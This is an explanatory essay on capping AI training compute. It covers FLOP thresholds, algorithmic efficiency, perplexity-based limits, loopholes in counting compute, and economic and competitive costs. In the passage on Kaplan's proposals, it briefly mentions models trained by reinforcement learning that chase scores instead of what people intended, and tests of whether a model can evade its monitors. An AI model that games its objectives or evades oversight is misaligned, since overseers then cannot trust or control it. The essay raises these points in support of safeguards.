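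Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP on its own would miss some capable models, according to the Chinese news site IT之家 (*Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*). Anthropic had supported that threshold in California's SB 53, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵ for regulating large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, Anthropic could train a more capable model than a less efficient rival under the same cap.

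Even within one company, more compute does not always mean a better model. OpenAI's early GPT models each used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before. But GPT-5 used less compute in pretraining, the main training run, than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to the Epoch AI estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

A cap also gives developers a reason to improve their algorithms, since that is the only legal way to build a stronger model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, twice the older estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests to put the models on a single scale of capability, which let them compare models that had never been scored on the same test.

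A regulator would have to divide the cap by that factor every year to keep its effect constant. The table starts from a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP and also shows how many H100s, running at half speed, could exceed each cap in a year.

| Time since the cap took effect | Cap if efficiency grows threefold a year | H100s needed to exceed it | Cap if efficiency grows sixfold a year | H100s needed to exceed it |
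|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10²⁵ FLOP | 630 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 630 |
| After one year | 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP | 210 | 1.7×10²⁴ FLOP | 110 |
| After two years | 1.1×10²⁴ FLOP | 70 | 2.8×10²³ FLOP | 18 |

Eighteen H100s would cost about $560,000 at the 2025 price and would fit in an ordinary office building. The cap would then forbid runs far too small for satellites or power records to reveal. Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 30% more compute each year. If efficiency also improves sixfold each year, a run that cost $20 million at the start would cost about $330,000 after two years.

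The regulator could instead leave the cap at 10²⁵ FLOP and let models improve as algorithms do. After two years, a run at the cap would match a run of 3.6×10²⁶ FLOP at the start. The cap would still prevent the gains from larger runs, so it would slow progress without stopping it.

Sixfold may not remain the right figure, either. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, studied OpenAI's figures for perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. On a logarithmic scale, perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, and OpenAI admits that its test data are limited. If the acceleration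 is real and better algorithms caused much of it, a schedule of cuts written into law in 2025 would already be out of date.

### Limits on something other than training compute

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published those figures because he wants developers to agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Unlike a limit on FLOP, a limit on perplexity would account for better algorithms.

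Perplexity measures a model after pretraining, so a limit based on it would miss the later reinforcement learning that teaches the model to solve problems. The Chinese-language article *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (IT之家, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparisons using an index that combines many capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same pretraining result, 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on the index. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit on pretraining would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, which scored 149.

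Kaplan also worries that developers would manipulate the measure once it became a legal limit, and that they would rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach models to chase scores instead of doing what people intended. He would combine several checks, including capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors working in the company, and a wait before developers use a new model to build the next. These checks measure the danger more directly, but they require judgements that a count of operations was meant to avoid, and a court can settle whether a run used 10²⁵ FLOP more easily than whether a model is good at evading its monitors.

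Dean and Larsen would limit the share of a company's compute that goes to research on stronger models. Unlike a cap on each training run, this limit would restrict the experiments that produce better algorithms. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year would probably be too short to prevent disaster, so they would use it to prepare stricter rules. The limit would depend on audits that can tell capability research from safety research.

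A compute cap has some value even if compute is an imperfect measure of danger. Algorithms still need chips to run on, and Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. With equally good algorithms, a developer will usually get more from a larger run than a smaller one. The evidence from Anthropic weakens the argument for a fixed cap of 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ FLOP much more than the argument for counting compute.

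### Legal gaps in counting compute

A cap also depends on which compute the law counts. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examined reporting thresholds in American and European rules, including the American order that President Trump has since revoked. They found that the rules did not clearly count four uses of compute that make a model more capable: further training of a finished model, using one model to train another, enlarging an existing model, and using more compute when a finished model answers questions.

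They recommend counting further training once it exceeds 15% of the original amount, and adjusting the total for models that build on earlier ones. They would also account for the compute a model uses to answer questions. This would be awkward for a cap on training, because users can increase that compute after inspectors have approved the run.

*Keep the Future Human*, one of the 2025 proposals for a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, would close several of the gaps by also counting the compute used for the models that a new model was built from. A fine-tuned model's total would include the compute of the original. The total for a smaller model trained on a larger one's output would include the compute of both. Discarded trial models would not count.

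Such rules would need records that a developer may not have. Most companies keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so a start-up that built on a rival's model could not add up the total itself. The regulator could record the compute behind every declared model and tell developers only whether building on it would take them over the cap. It could not do this for undeclared models or for models from countries outside the agreement.

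### What a cap costs

The largest cost of a cap may be the benefits that people give up. If a cap delayed by one year AI that would add 1% to the world's annual output of roughly $100 trillion, the delay would cost about $1 trillion. The valuation behind the extinction bounties puts the loss of everyone alive at $82 quadrillion. By that valuation, the cap would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 82,000. A government that thought large training runs posed no risk of extinction would count only the $1 trillion loss.

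The columnist behind Semafor's *View* thinks that existing models could drive innovation and growth for years even if frontier development stopped, as long as companies built enough data centres to run them. That would make a short pause less harmful, but it would do less for people waiting for something that current models cannot do.

Gan's paper compares the losses more carefully, using a model in which a laboratory divides its compute among stronger models, safety research and customers. Slowing research on stronger models delays both better models and the point at which the laboratory can turn its research chips over to customers. Taking compute from customers reduces their service immediately. Gan finds that cutting research does less harm than cutting customers' compute if research uses more than about 64% of the total. According to one frontier company's accounts for 2026, at least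 73% of its compute spending was for uses other than serving paying customers.

Gan's figures come from assumed risks, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed in one case. In the model, a regulator can also move compute in small steps, whereas a cap stops a large run altogether. Without a rule on how the company may use the freed chips, it could run smaller experiments that improve its algorithms.

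A cap would reduce competition. The Scher draft would let people keep using existing models, so a company that had trained a very large model before the cap would keep a product that no newcomer could legally match. Developers would also have a reason to start their largest runs as soon as a legislature began debating a cap, and a cautious company that waited would be stuck behind those that hurried. One of Fist and colleagues' tests for any policy on pacing is whether it avoids systematically disadvantaging more cautious laboratories, and a cap without a retroactive start date would probably fail that test.

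They also want to avoid regulation that officials or companies could misuse to concentrate power. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes Plan A, which would deal with this risk by making all AI research public and allowing dozens of companies to catch up with the leaders while the world delayed superintelligence until 2040. But publishing better algorithms reduces the number of chips a hidden developer needs. backslashN notes that the plan assumed inspectors would watch every cluster large enough to use the published methods. If strong models need far less than 10²⁶ FLOP, many unwatched clusters may be large enough.

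Critics fear that monitoring would give governments too much power. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that drug factories and pharmacies already have to register with the American government and accept inspections to handle medicines such as Xanax, which are still cheap. The essay guesses that similar rules would raise chip prices by a few percent, while the price of computation falls by about 30% a year. This answers the complaint about paperwork better than the one about power, because Plan A would eventually let either the United States or China halt the chips in any data centre, and drug inspectors have no comparable power over pharmacies in other countries.

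A country that capped training compute on its own could also lose its lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy. The article therefore concludes that limits on American compute would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it.
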